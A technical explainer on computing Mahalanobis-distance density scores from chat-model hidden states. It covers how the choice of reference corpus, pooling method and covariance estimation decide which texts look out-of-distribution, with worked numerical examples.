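# Choosing a reference corpus for hidden-state density scores in chat models

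## How a hidden-state density score works

A hidden-state density score measures how unusual a piece of text is for a language model. To compute it, an engineer runs the text through the model, records its hidden states (the numbers it computes internally), and measures how far they lie from the same model's hidden states for a chosen set of other texts, called the reference corpus. The reference corpus determines what counts as normal, so a high score means only that the text is unlike that corpus, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Engineers use these scores to flag inputs outside the model's intended use and answers that are likely to be poor, so that the system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

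In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned (further trained) the summarization model PEGASUS on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles paired with short summaries. A common failure on CNN articles was that the model wrote "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words were not useful as a warning, because they tended to be higher for CNN and Daily Mail articles than for BBC ones. Ren and colleagues therefore used the model's internal numbers instead.

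### From a text to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a hidden state for every token, a vector that often contains thousands of numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), describes the premise behind using these vectors to catch errors, which is that hidden states from factual and fabricated answers occupy different regions of the vector space. How well this premise holds has to be measured case by case.

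A 500-token article yields 500 vectors at each layer, but a simple density score is computed from just one. Ren and colleagues average the vectors, a step usually called mean pooling. If h₁ to h_L are the final-layer hidden states of a text with L tokens, the text's vector is h = (h₁ + … + h_L) / L.

Averaging a text's token vectors loses information. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small artificial example. Every normal text has two tokens, one near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Every abnormal text has one token near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No abnormal token lies close to a normal one, but both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages can tell them apart.

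One remedy is to compute a distance for each token and then average the distances, instead of averaging first. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) do this in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, and it would separate the two kinds of text in the artificial case. The paper also computes distances at every layer instead of only the last, and for most of its datasets the middle layers gave the best token-level scores. So "the hidden state of a text" depends on how the engineer pools and which layer they use, even before they pick a reference corpus. In the formulas below, h is a single vector, however the engineer obtained it.

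### The distance

The method comes from image recognition. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) worked with networks that sort pictures into classes. Such a network can assign high confidence to a picture unlike anything in its training set, because confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes, and a very strange picture may be far from it. Lee and colleagues instead used the network's internal features, fitting a Gaussian (a many-dimensional bell curve) to the features of each class. Each class had its own centre, but all classes shared one estimate of spread. A new picture's score was its distance to the nearest class.

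In one test, with a network trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset, they set the threshold so that 95% of normal pictures passed. The best earlier method then caught 45.6% of the foreign pictures and theirs caught 90.9%. (Their full method also combined several layers and slightly altered each picture before scoring it, so the distance alone does not account for the whole gain.)

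A model that writes free text has no classes to sort by. Ren and colleagues accordingly fit a single Gaussian to all the vectors of the reference corpus. Two quantities describe it. The mean μ is the average of the reference vectors, the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix Σ is a square table that records how much each coordinate varies across the reference corpus and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The score of a new vector h is then its squared Mahalanobis distance (MD):

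MD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The difference h − μ is the arrow from the centre of the cloud to the new text. The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales that arrow, shrinking it in directions where the reference texts vary a lot and stretching it where they hardly vary. Multiplying the result by the original arrow, written as a row (the raised ᵀ), gives one number. Without Σ⁻¹, the formula would give the ordinary squared distance. The Mahalanobis distance is strictly the square root of this number, but work on language models mostly uses the name for the squared form.

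Suppose that hidden states had only two coordinates, that the reference corpus had its mean at (0, 0), and that its covariance matrix and the inverse were

Σ = [5 4; 4 5] and Σ⁻¹ = (1/9) × [5 −4; −4 5],

with a semicolon between the rows. Each coordinate has variance 5. The 4s mean that the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so the cloud is a long ellipse along the rising diagonal. Now take one text at (3, 3) and another at (3, −3). Both lie about 4.2 units from the centre by ordinary distance. None of their coordinates is remarkable on its own either, since 3 is only about 1.3 standard deviations from the mean. For the first text, Σ⁻¹ times h is (1/3, 1/3), and the MD is 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. For the second, Σ⁻¹ times h is (3, −3), and the MD is 3 × 3 + (−3) × (−3) = 18.

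Hofmann and colleagues write the formula as a sum of squares over separate directions, which shows why the two scores differ. The reference texts have a variance of 9 along the rising diagonal and only 1 across it. Both new texts have an ordinary squared distance of 18. Dividing by the variance gives a score of 18/9 = 2 for the first text, which lies entirely along the diagonal, and 18/1 = 18 for the second, which lies entirely across it. The average MD of the reference texts equals the number of dimensions, here 2. The first text is therefore about as far out as a typical reference text, while the second has a combination of coordinates that almost never occurs in the reference corpus.

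The word "density" comes from a second reading of the same number. A Gaussian assigns a probability density to every point, high near the centre and low far out. Ren and colleagues write out its negative logarithm for a vector with d coordinates:

−log p(h) = (d/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ| + ½ MD(h)

The first two terms depend on the reference corpus but not on the text under test, so they add the same constant to every text. (|Σ| is the determinant of Σ, a measure of the cloud's overall volume.) Ranking texts by increasing MD therefore ranks them from most to least probable under the fitted Gaussian. In the example, the constant is about 2.9, so the two texts come out at 3.9 and 11.9. The difference of 8 on a natural logarithmic scale makes the first text about 3,000 times as probable as the second.

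This probability is calculated from the fitted Gaussian, which may describe the actual distribution of hidden states well or badly. The formula also doesn't measure truth, so a false sentence gets a low score if its hidden states resemble those of the reference texts.

### Prompts, answers and cost

The same formula can score either the model's input or its output. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the training articles and another to their reference summaries, then scored new articles against the first and new summaries against the second. In a chat model, a single network reads the prompt and writes the answer, so the choice is which tokens to pool. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) averages the last hidden states over the generated tokens only. A prompt score is available before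 the model starts writing, while an answer score comes later but can reflect what the model wrote.

Either way, the score takes little extra computation, because the model already computes the hidden states as it runs. The score adds a subtraction and a matrix multiplication. Many competing methods instead have the model answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Vazhentsev and colleagues timed both kinds and found that the leading sampling methods, with five sampled answers per question, added 315–700% to the normal running time. Their own methods, which compute distances at every layer and feed them into a small regression, added 5.3–7.6%.

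Most of the computation happens once, at the start, when the engineer runs the reference corpus through the model and stores μ and Σ. Ren and colleagues used 10,000 articles for this, and Vashurin and colleagues set aside 1,000 training examples per dataset. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 16.8 million entries, far fewer than the billions of parameters in a model of that size, though estimating that many entries well from a limited corpus is difficult. The method requires access to the hidden states, so it can't be used on models that a provider offers only as a service that returns text.

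### Judging a ranking

An MD of 18 or 4,000 means little by itself. Researchers judge density scores by how they rank a set of test items, and two measures of that ranking are common in the literature.

The first is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that an error gets a higher score than a non-error. Suppose a model gives five answers with density scores of 18, 11, 7, 4 and 2, and the answers scoring 18 and 7 are wrong. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer at 18 outscores all three right answers, and the one at 7 outscores two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that errors tend to score lower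 than non-errors.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is a more practical metric that measures how much accuracy improves among the remaining answers when the system rejects the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the share of correct answers among those the system keeps as it rejects the same five answers one by one.

| Answers rejected | By density score | By a perfect ranking | At random (expected) |
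|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

The dip in the third row comes from the correct answer at 11, which the system throws out while the wrong one at 7 stays in. PRR compares the gain over random rejection with the gain that a perfect ranking would bring. Researchers compute it from the areas under the three curves; with five items, the averages can stand in for the areas:

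PRR = (0.803 − 0.600) / (0.870 − 0.600) = 0.75

The density score thus achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over random rejection. A PRR of 0 means a score does no better than random rejection, and a negative PRR means it does worse. Reversing the ranking of the five scores would give an AUROC of 0.17 and a PRR of −0.79.

AUROC requires a yes-or-no label for every item, so long answers scored on a scale need a cut-off. Agnimo and colleagues count a long answer as an error when its factuality score, which runs from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have set these cut-offs rather arbitrarily, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. They prefer PRR, which also works with graded quality.

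The meaning of an AUROC figure also depends on what the label stands for. In work on OOD detection, the label is usually the dataset a text came from, so a high AUROC means that the score separates, for example, CNN articles from BBC articles. In work on errors, the label is whether the answer was right. A score can do very well at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

### When the reference corpus comes with the model

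The reference corpus was easy to choose for the BBC summarizer. Ren and colleagues fitted their Gaussians to examples from XSum, the dataset used to train the model. XSum was public, contained one kind of text, and represented what users of a BBC summarizer would be expected to send. Differing from the reference corpus therefore meant nearly the same thing as differing from the model's intended use. The plain input score separated casual dialogues from BBC articles almost without error, but its AUROC was only 0.65 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Subtracting the distance to a broad sample of web text improved that result.

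A general-purpose chat model comes with no such dataset. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that the training data for these models are extremely large and usually not public. Hofmann and colleagues add that developers train the models in several phases, so it is unclear which distribution should count as normal. Computing the score still requires estimating μ and Σ from actual texts, so some other collection has to take the place of the BBC articles.

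## What "training distribution" can mean for a chat model

The BBC summarizer also went through general pretraining, but its last dataset determined its task. A chat model goes through more training stages, and none of their datasets is as clear a choice for defining what is normal.

### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published the data for every stage.

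Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly crawled text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and question answering. The smaller of the two model sizes, with 7 billion parameters, then trains on another 50 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but isn't yet a chat assistant.

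Ai2 turns the base model into a chat model with three further kinds of training. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to 2,152,112 prompts, including conversations, maths problems, programming tasks and records of software tool use. Preference training uses 259,922 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and teaches the model to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones.

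These stages overlap. The midtraining data already contain instructions and worked reasoning, and Ai2 starts instruction-tuning its ordinary chat model from a version it had already tuned to reason at length.

In the later stages it is also less clear which texts the model "learned from". Ettinger and colleagues made many of their preference pairs by having a 32-billion-parameter model write the better answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model write the worse one. Both answers are training data, but training pushes the model away from the worse one. If the reference corpus included all the preference data, both would count as equally normal.

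Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of answers, because the model writes the answers itself and they change during training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, faced this problem when it trained Olmo 3 models with eight sampled answers per prompt. The training method uses differences in reward among the eight answers, so a prompt provides no learning signal if they all earn the same reward. *WildTrace* therefore counts a prompt as training data only if its answers produced a learning signal.

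Pretraining supplies nearly all of a chat model's training text, but most of that text looks nothing like a chat, and chat models process the two kinds of text differently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports the entropy of next-token predictions from Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the model is certain. The median was 1.74 on web text and 0.02 on the model's own replies.

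They found a related difference in how the hidden states moved as uncertainty rose. The directions of movement when the base model read web text were almost unrelated to those when the chat model read its own replies. They found much the same when they kept the chat model and format fixed and changed only who had written the assistant's turns. A text can therefore be familiar to a chat model and still produce hidden states unlike those of its conversations.

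Instruction data have the right format, but other models often wrote the answers. Ai2, for example, replaced older answers in its collection with ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Hidden states collected on those answers may differ from the ones the chat model produces on its own answers.

### From distance to reliability

The case for using a density score as a warning rests on three premises:

1. The reference corpus represents what the model learned.
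2. If a text's hidden state is far from that corpus, the model learned little about such text.
3. Where the model learned little, its output is unreliable.

All three premises are plausible for the BBC summarizer, which had a narrow task and failed visibly on articles from another publisher. Work on larger models often takes them for granted. Agnimo and colleagues, for instance, interpret a small distance directly as low uncertainty and a large one as high uncertainty.

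A reference corpus may not represent what the model learned. Ten thousand articles of 500 tokens each total 5 million tokens, less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate the average, just as a poll of a few thousand people can describe a country. But it will probably contain nothing on a subject covered by one document in a million, even if the model learned that subject well. Most reference corpora are not random samples of the training data, so their averages may be wrong too.

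Distance would be a better sign of little learning if training on a text clearly changed how a model responds to it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a change in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, by comparing texts from its training data with similar texts from outside it. The study matched the two groups in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. A simple classifier that saw only the words could not tell the groups apart (AUROC 0.50). Of 18 detection methods that use the model, the best reached an average AUROC of only 0.68.

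These methods mostly use the model's output probabilities, so the result is not a direct test of hidden-state distances, but it suggests that training on a text leaves little detectable trace once subject and style are matched. When Shi and colleagues let the two groups differ in distribution, AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42. A density score that seems to identify text the model never trained on may likewise be detecting differences in subject and style.

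A model can handle a text well even when its hidden states are far from those of the reference corpus. For example, a recipe typed entirely in capitals may have unusual hidden states, but the model can still follow it easily.

The most plausible premise is that a model's output is unreliable where the model learned little. But an engineer who lets low-scoring answers through also assumes that output is reliable wherever the model learned a lot. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that well-trained base models should still make certain kinds of errors, even with error-free training data.

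Factual questions show the practical difficulty. On a subset of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model answered 3.3% correctly without tools and 79.2% with web search. These questions are about as ordinary as a chat model's inputs get. To be useful here, a density score would have to respond to the fact the model lacks, even though the question looks normal in every other way.

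Vazhentsev and colleagues make a related argument against using pretraining data as the reference. Besides citing the size of the data and the lack of access to them, they argue that the model would probably perform unevenly on the data and could do poorly on some tasks. A Gaussian fitted to all the data would then treat those tasks as normal too. This objection matters more than the lack of access, because it would still hold if the data were published. Because of this objection, they fit their scores only to answers that pass a quality check.

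They expected this but did not measure it. Results for Olmo 3 fit the expectation, since having many puzzles in the training data evidently doesn't determine how well a model solves them. The instruction data include 159,882 logic-puzzle prompts, about 7% of the total. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.0% on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, and the finished chat model scored 32.9%. The 32-billion-parameter chat model scored 61.7%. Ettinger and colleagues do not state whether the training puzzles are the same type as ZebraLogic's, and a difference could explain part of the smaller model's low scores.

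### Three things a reference corpus can represent

A reference corpus for a chat model can represent the text its developers trained it on, the tasks it does well, or the inputs its operator (whoever runs the service) expects. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, takes the operator's view and defines out-of-distribution (OOD) text as text that differs from the deployment reference, whether or not the model saw such text in pretraining.

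An engineer would sample the training data to represent training, use checked prompts and answers to represent competence, and use real or realistic requests to represent expected use. XSum could represent all three reasonably well for the BBC summarizer.

Suppose a public library runs an English-language chat service where visitors ask about local rules and get help with homework. The table shows three hypothetical requests that illustrate how the meanings differ.

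| Request | In the training data? | Does the model do it well? | Does the library expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of an obscure fishing by-law, which the model has memorized | Yes, but rarely | Yes | Yes |
| A common type of logic puzzle | Yes, often | No | Yes |
| A fluent request in Portuguese | Yes | Yes | No |

A reference corpus of 10,000 documents probably contains nothing like the by-law, so the request may get a high score whichever of the three things the corpus represents, even though there is no good reason to flag it.

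A legal text could also get a low score for reasons unrelated to memorization. Ren and colleagues tested a translation model on legal sentences from a different source than its training data. Their plain input distance barely separated these sentences from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.51. Of all their test sets, the legal one shared the most individual words with the training data, which they suggest may partly explain the result. A legal text's score may therefore depend more on its vocabulary than on whether the model has seen it.

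The logic puzzle is the dangerous case, because the model gets it wrong and the score is likely to be low. Puzzles are common in the training data and in homework, so a corpus drawn from either will make them look normal. A corpus of correct answers would leave out any type of puzzle that the model always fails, but the model usually fails only some puzzles of a given type. If it solves a third of them, those solutions will be in the corpus, and the score will help only if failed attempts have noticeably different hidden states from successful ones.

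The library may want the Portuguese request flagged even though the answer would be good, perhaps because none of its staff could check it. A sample of the instruction data would work badly here because about one in 22 of Olmo 3's instruction prompts comes from a multilingual collection, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 465 such prompts. A corpus of English questions from library visitors would be more suitable. But if a researcher then judged the score by how well it predicts wrong answers, the flag on the Portuguese request would count as a mistake.

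### Models with published training data

Building a reference corpus that represents the training data requires a model whose developers have released that data. When choosing a model for their benchmark, Shi and colleagues found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 gave complete access to pretraining, midtraining and post-training data. Older open projects such as Pythia cover only pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues also describe Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open.

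Some releases are only partly open. Ai2 (2025) says its Tülu 3 405B applies fully open post-training recipes, but the model starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public. An engineer could therefore sample the post-training data but not the pretraining data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five small base models in November 2026, but that release includes no chat model to test.

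With Olmo 3, the procedure would be fairly simple. Ai2 provides a 150-billion-token sample of the pretraining mix for people with limited computing power. An engineer could run documents from this sample through the finished chat model and store the mean and covariance of the hidden states. The mix is a better source than the larger 9-trillion-token pool Ai2 also released, because the mix reflects what Ai2 used in training, including the sources it repeated.

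Deciding how to weight the stages is harder. Pretraining accounts for about 97% of the tokens used to build the 7-billion-parameter base model. In a sample proportional to tokens, the instruction examples would hardly affect the mean, even though they did much to make the model a chat assistant. Fitting a separate Gaussian to each stage avoids the weighting, but the engineer then has to decide which of several scores to act on.

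A short literature search found no density score fitted to a chat model's own published training data. Researchers have used such data for other purposes. For example, Ai2 reports that the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

The closest work found is *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, on one billion hidden states. They collected these by running Llama models on FineWeb, a public web corpus often used for pretraining. This approach can learn the distribution of hidden states without assuming that it is Gaussian. But FineWeb is a stand-in for Llama's unpublished training data, and Luo and colleagues used the diffusion model to steer Llama's output and locate concepts inside Llama, not to score novelty.

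In one check, they fitted the diffusion model to the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, used it to reconstruct hidden states on web text, and put the reconstructions back into the language model. This raised prediction loss by 0.051 in the base version and 0.086 in the chat version. A distribution learned from the base model therefore still described the chat model's hidden states fairly well on web text, but the check did not cover conversations.

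OLMo 2 would allow a more direct test. A researcher could fit a Gaussian to the model's hidden states on a sample of its training data, then use distance from that Gaussian to score the matched texts that Shi and colleagues collected from inside and outside the training data. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that the distance is almost useless for telling whether the model trained on a particular text. If the same score worked well on other datasets, differences in subject, style or difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

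## How a corpus's centre, spread and size decide what looks novel

The reference corpus affects the density score only through the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. Two corpora with no documents in common would therefore give every new text the same score if their means and covariances matched.

### Three corpora, three rankings

Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, though real ones have no axes this tidy. One describes a text's form and runs from 0 for a chat message to 4 for a web page. The other describes its subject, with 0 for everyday matters and 3 for specialist medicine. The engineer has three possible corpora, and form and subject vary independently in each.

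| Corpus | Mean (form, subject) | Standard deviation (form, subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| Web text | (4, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Medical questions | (0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) |

When the coordinates are independent, the squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) is the sum of the squared gaps from the mean on each axis, with each gap measured in standard deviations. A medical chat prompt at (0, 3) is three standard deviations from the instruction data's mean in subject and zero in form, so its score is 0² + 3² = 9.

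| Text | Instruction data | Web text | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat prompt (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 36 |
| Medical chat prompt (0, 3) | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Everyday web page (4, 0) | 64 | 0 | 100 |

The average reference text scores 2 here. For Gaussian data, a threshold of 6 would flag about 5% of a corpus's own texts. Each of the three texts scores below 6 under exactly one corpus.

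The everyday prompt and the web page swap places between the first two columns because the centre moves from one to the other. Their penalties differ in size because the corpora differ in spread. The two texts are 4 units apart in form, which is eight standard deviations for the instruction data but only four for the more varied web text. The web page's penalty against the instruction data is therefore 64, while the prompt's penalty against the web text is 16.

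The two chat prompts swap places between the instruction data and the medical questions, again because the centre has moved. The penalty for a difference of 3 in subject rises from 9 to 36, because the medical corpus covers a narrower range of subjects. Under web text, the same difference adds only 1, because web pages cover so many subjects that specialist medicine is one standard deviation from the average.

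The medical prompt's score of 17 under web text is therefore easy to misread. It is well above the threshold, but 16 of those points come from the prompt being a chat message, so a question about the weather would score almost as high.

These differences also look clearer in two dimensions than they would in a real model. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) gives d + ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ as the average score of texts with the same covariance as the reference corpus but a different mean, where d is the number of dimensions and Δ is the difference between the means. For medical prompts scored against the instruction data, the second term is 9. In two dimensions, this raises the average from 2 to 11. In 4,096 dimensions, it would raise the average from 4,096 to 4,105, while the scores of Gaussian reference texts have a standard deviation of about 90. If medical prompts differed from the reference corpus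 in this one direction only, the AUROC would be about 0.53. A second term of 64 would raise it to only about 0.69. The score changes much only if texts differ from the corpus in many directions, or in a few where the corpus hardly varies.

### Background shift and semantic shift

The two axes resemble a distinction that Arora, Huang and He (2021) draw for text classifiers in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Semantic features depend on the label the classifier has to predict, and background features do not. Giving book reviews to a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive is a background shift, because words such as "best" still mean the same. Giving a request for meal vouchers to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a class that was not in its training data.

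Form is a background feature for almost anything a chat model does, but whether subject is one depends on the task. For an assistant that sends each question to the right department, a medical question may be a new class and thus a semantic shift. For one that summarizes whatever it receives, medical vocabulary is background, just as books and films were for the review classifier. A chat model has no fixed set of labels to determine which case applies. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't use labels either, so it weights form and subject only by how much each varies in the reference corpus.

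Arora and colleagues compared a classifier's confidence with perplexity, a density score that measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, on background and semantic shifts. They computed perplexity with a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the reference data. Perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of 12 background shifts, but confidence did better on both semantic shifts, with 0.79 against 0.60 for news from unseen categories and 0.89 against 0.75 for encyclopedia entries. Perplexity isn't a hidden-state distance, so the numbers may not carry over, but the explanation probably does, since a density score also responds to features unrelated to the task.

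This sensitivity can be a drawback. When Arora and colleagues used short film reviews as the reference and Yelp reviews of businesses as the new data, perplexity separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987. But the classifier was slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews (94.4%) than on the film reviews (93.8%). A system that filtered out texts with high perplexity would have rejected reviews that the classifier could label correctly.

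Confidence scores can instead make unfamiliar text look familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) reports that some detectors did worse than random on a shift between the same two kinds of review. The suggested reason is that the classifier is more confident on the unfamiliar Yelp reviews because they are longer and contain more clues.

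### Pooling corpora

An engineer who cannot decide between instruction data and web text might combine them in equal parts and fit one Gaussian to the mixture. The pooled mean is (2, 0). The variance in form is the average of the two corpora's variances plus the squared distance of each centre from the pooled mean, which is (0.25 + 1)/2 + 2² = 4.625. The variance in subject is only the average of the two variances, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, because both corpora have the same average subject.

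The point (2, 0) now scores 0, the lowest possible score. It might represent a page of frequently asked questions, halfway between a conversation and an article. The page is typical of neither dataset, since it is four standard deviations from the instruction data and two from the web text. The medical chat prompt scores 2.66, barely above the average of 2.

One remedy is to fit a separate Gaussian to each corpus and use the distance to the nearest one. Another is a mixture model, whose density is a weighted sum of the separate Gaussians' densities. The table compares both with the pooled score. The mixture score is the negative log density of an equally weighted mixture, so a higher score again means more unusual.

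| Text | One pooled Gaussian | Nearest of two Gaussians | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat prompt (0, 0) | 0.86 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Everyday web page (4, 0) | 0.86 | 0 | 3.63 |
| Question-and-answer page (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 5.61 |
| Medical chat prompt (0, 3) | 2.66 | 9 | 6.33 |

Both remedies rank the question-and-answer page above the everyday texts, but they differ on the everyday web page. This page lies at the centre of its own corpus, so its distance to the nearest centre is 0. The mixture still gives it a higher score than the everyday prompt, because web text is spread over a wider area and its density is therefore lower even at the centre.

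The mixture's weights can also change which text looks more novel. If web text had 97% of the weight, roughly pretraining's share of the tokens used to build Olmo 3's smaller base model, the everyday prompt would score 4.65 and the web page 2.97, reversing their order. An engineer who uses a mixture has to decide how common each kind of text should be, but the distance to the nearest Gaussian does not depend on that decision.

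When the corpus covers many domains, the engineer also has to decide how many Gaussians to fit. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which looks for harmful prompts by comparing them with benign ones, chooses the number with the Bayesian information criterion, a formula that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. It fits the mixture to a few summary statistics instead of raw hidden states, which keeps the number of parameters manageable. In 4,096 dimensions, each additional Gaussian adds a large covariance matrix, which takes more texts to estimate.

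The separate Gaussians can instead share one covariance matrix, as the classes did in Lee and colleagues' image detector. Each Gaussian keeps its own centre, but the spreads are still averaged. In the example, the shared variances would be 0.625 for form and 5 for subject. The question-and-answer page would then score 6.4, but the medical prompt would score 1.8 and pass unnoticed.

Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a new text to the closest texts in the reference corpus, without fitting a shape to the corpus. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a point that differs from every member of a corpus although its distance from the mean is unremarkable, then recommends a nearest-neighbour method that uses the Mahalanobis distance. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), a study of models that control robots, tests both a mixture score and a nearest-neighbour score.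 For the nearest-neighbour score, it uses only the closest neighbour, on the grounds that averaging over several could hide rare anomalies.

If the score uses only one neighbour, a single stray document in the reference corpus makes everything near it look normal. Storage also grows with the corpus, and 100,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers take up about 24 times as much space as one covariance matrix. Nearest neighbours don't guarantee a sensible ranking either. In Saghir's test, a distance based on ten neighbours ranked ironic tweets as more normal than the non-ironic reference tweets.

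Some experiments suggest that one pooled Gaussian works about as well as several. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned classifiers to recognize what users of a dialogue system wanted. Distance to one overall centre worked about as well as distance to the nearest class centre, and was steadier with less training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, got an AUROC of 0.94 with either method when they tested an image classifier on photographs of house numbers.

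This is partly because two centres differ along only one direction, so replacing them with one centre inflates the variance in just one of thousands of directions. A text that is unusual in any other direction still gets a high score. But both studies used a shared covariance in the version with several centres, so they did not test what happens when corpora with very different spreads are combined. In the example, the medical prompt's score drops from 9 to 2.66 mainly because the spreads are averaged.

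Fine-tuning may also have helped. In one of Podolskiy and colleagues' datasets, which had 150 classes, foreign requests stood out in the directions beyond the 150 with the most variance. They found no such pattern in the same network before fine-tuning. A chat model hasn't been trained to sort texts into the engineer's chosen domains, so comparing pooled and separate Gaussians is safer than assuming they will agree.

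### Too few texts for the number of dimensions

The example so far assumes the engineer knows each corpus's true mean and covariance. In practice, the engineer has to estimate both from a limited number of texts, and the covariance is much harder to estimate than the mean.

Three points in space always lie on a plane, so they don't vary at right angles to it. In the same way, n vectors vary around their average in at most n − 1 directions. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, prove this for the covariance matrices that astronomers estimate from simulations. With 1,000 texts, one averaged vector per text and 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,096 − 999 = 3,097 directions have no variance. The score divides by the variance in each direction, which is impossible when the variance is zero.

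Reference corpora of 1,000 examples are common in published work. Like Vashurin and colleagues, Agnimo and colleagues used 1,000 training examples for each of their four tasks, with chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter models, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

A simple way to make the division possible is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance*, from the software library behind Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, tries 10⁻¹⁵, then 10⁻¹⁴, and so on up to 10⁻¹, stopping at the first value for which it computes no negative variance in any direction. True variances are never negative, but rounding errors can make a zero slightly negative. The constant therefore depends mostly on rounding and very little on how the texts vary.

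Suppose the program uses a constant of 10⁻⁶. A new text that deviates by 0.01 in one of the empty directions adds 0.01²/10⁻⁶ = 100 to its score. If it deviates by that much in all 3,097, the total added is 309,700. The reference texts have no deviation in the empty directions. As long as the constant is small compared with the nonzero variances, every reference text scores about 998, whether or not it is typical of the corpus.

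The score then mainly measures how much of a text's vector lies outside the space that the reference vectors span. This can still be informative, because a foreign text may well have a larger component outside that space than a familiar one. But a new text of the right kind will also have some component there. The score also counts a deviation of 0.01 equally in every empty direction, even if some of those directions would have varied widely in a larger corpus. With a constant of 10⁻¹, the same deviation would add only 0.001 per direction, so the ranking can change with a setting that few users will notice.

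Another option is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores the empty directions. Hartlap and colleagues strongly advise against it when there are too few observations, because its error depends on the true covariance, so no simple factor can correct it.

Having more texts than dimensions helps but does not remove the problem. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) estimated covariance matrices for 768-dimensional BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. The directions with the least variance had variances around 10⁻¹², so even slight deviations along them could produce enormous scores.

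### Shrinkage, fewer dimensions and outliers

Shrinkage replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a blend of that matrix and a much simpler one:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α v I

Here v is the average variance across all directions, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and α is a number between 0 and 1. Mattera (2026) explains in *Covariance shrinkage for cosmological inference with Sellentin–Heavens-type likelihoods* that the blend leaves the directions unchanged and pulls each variance towards the average.

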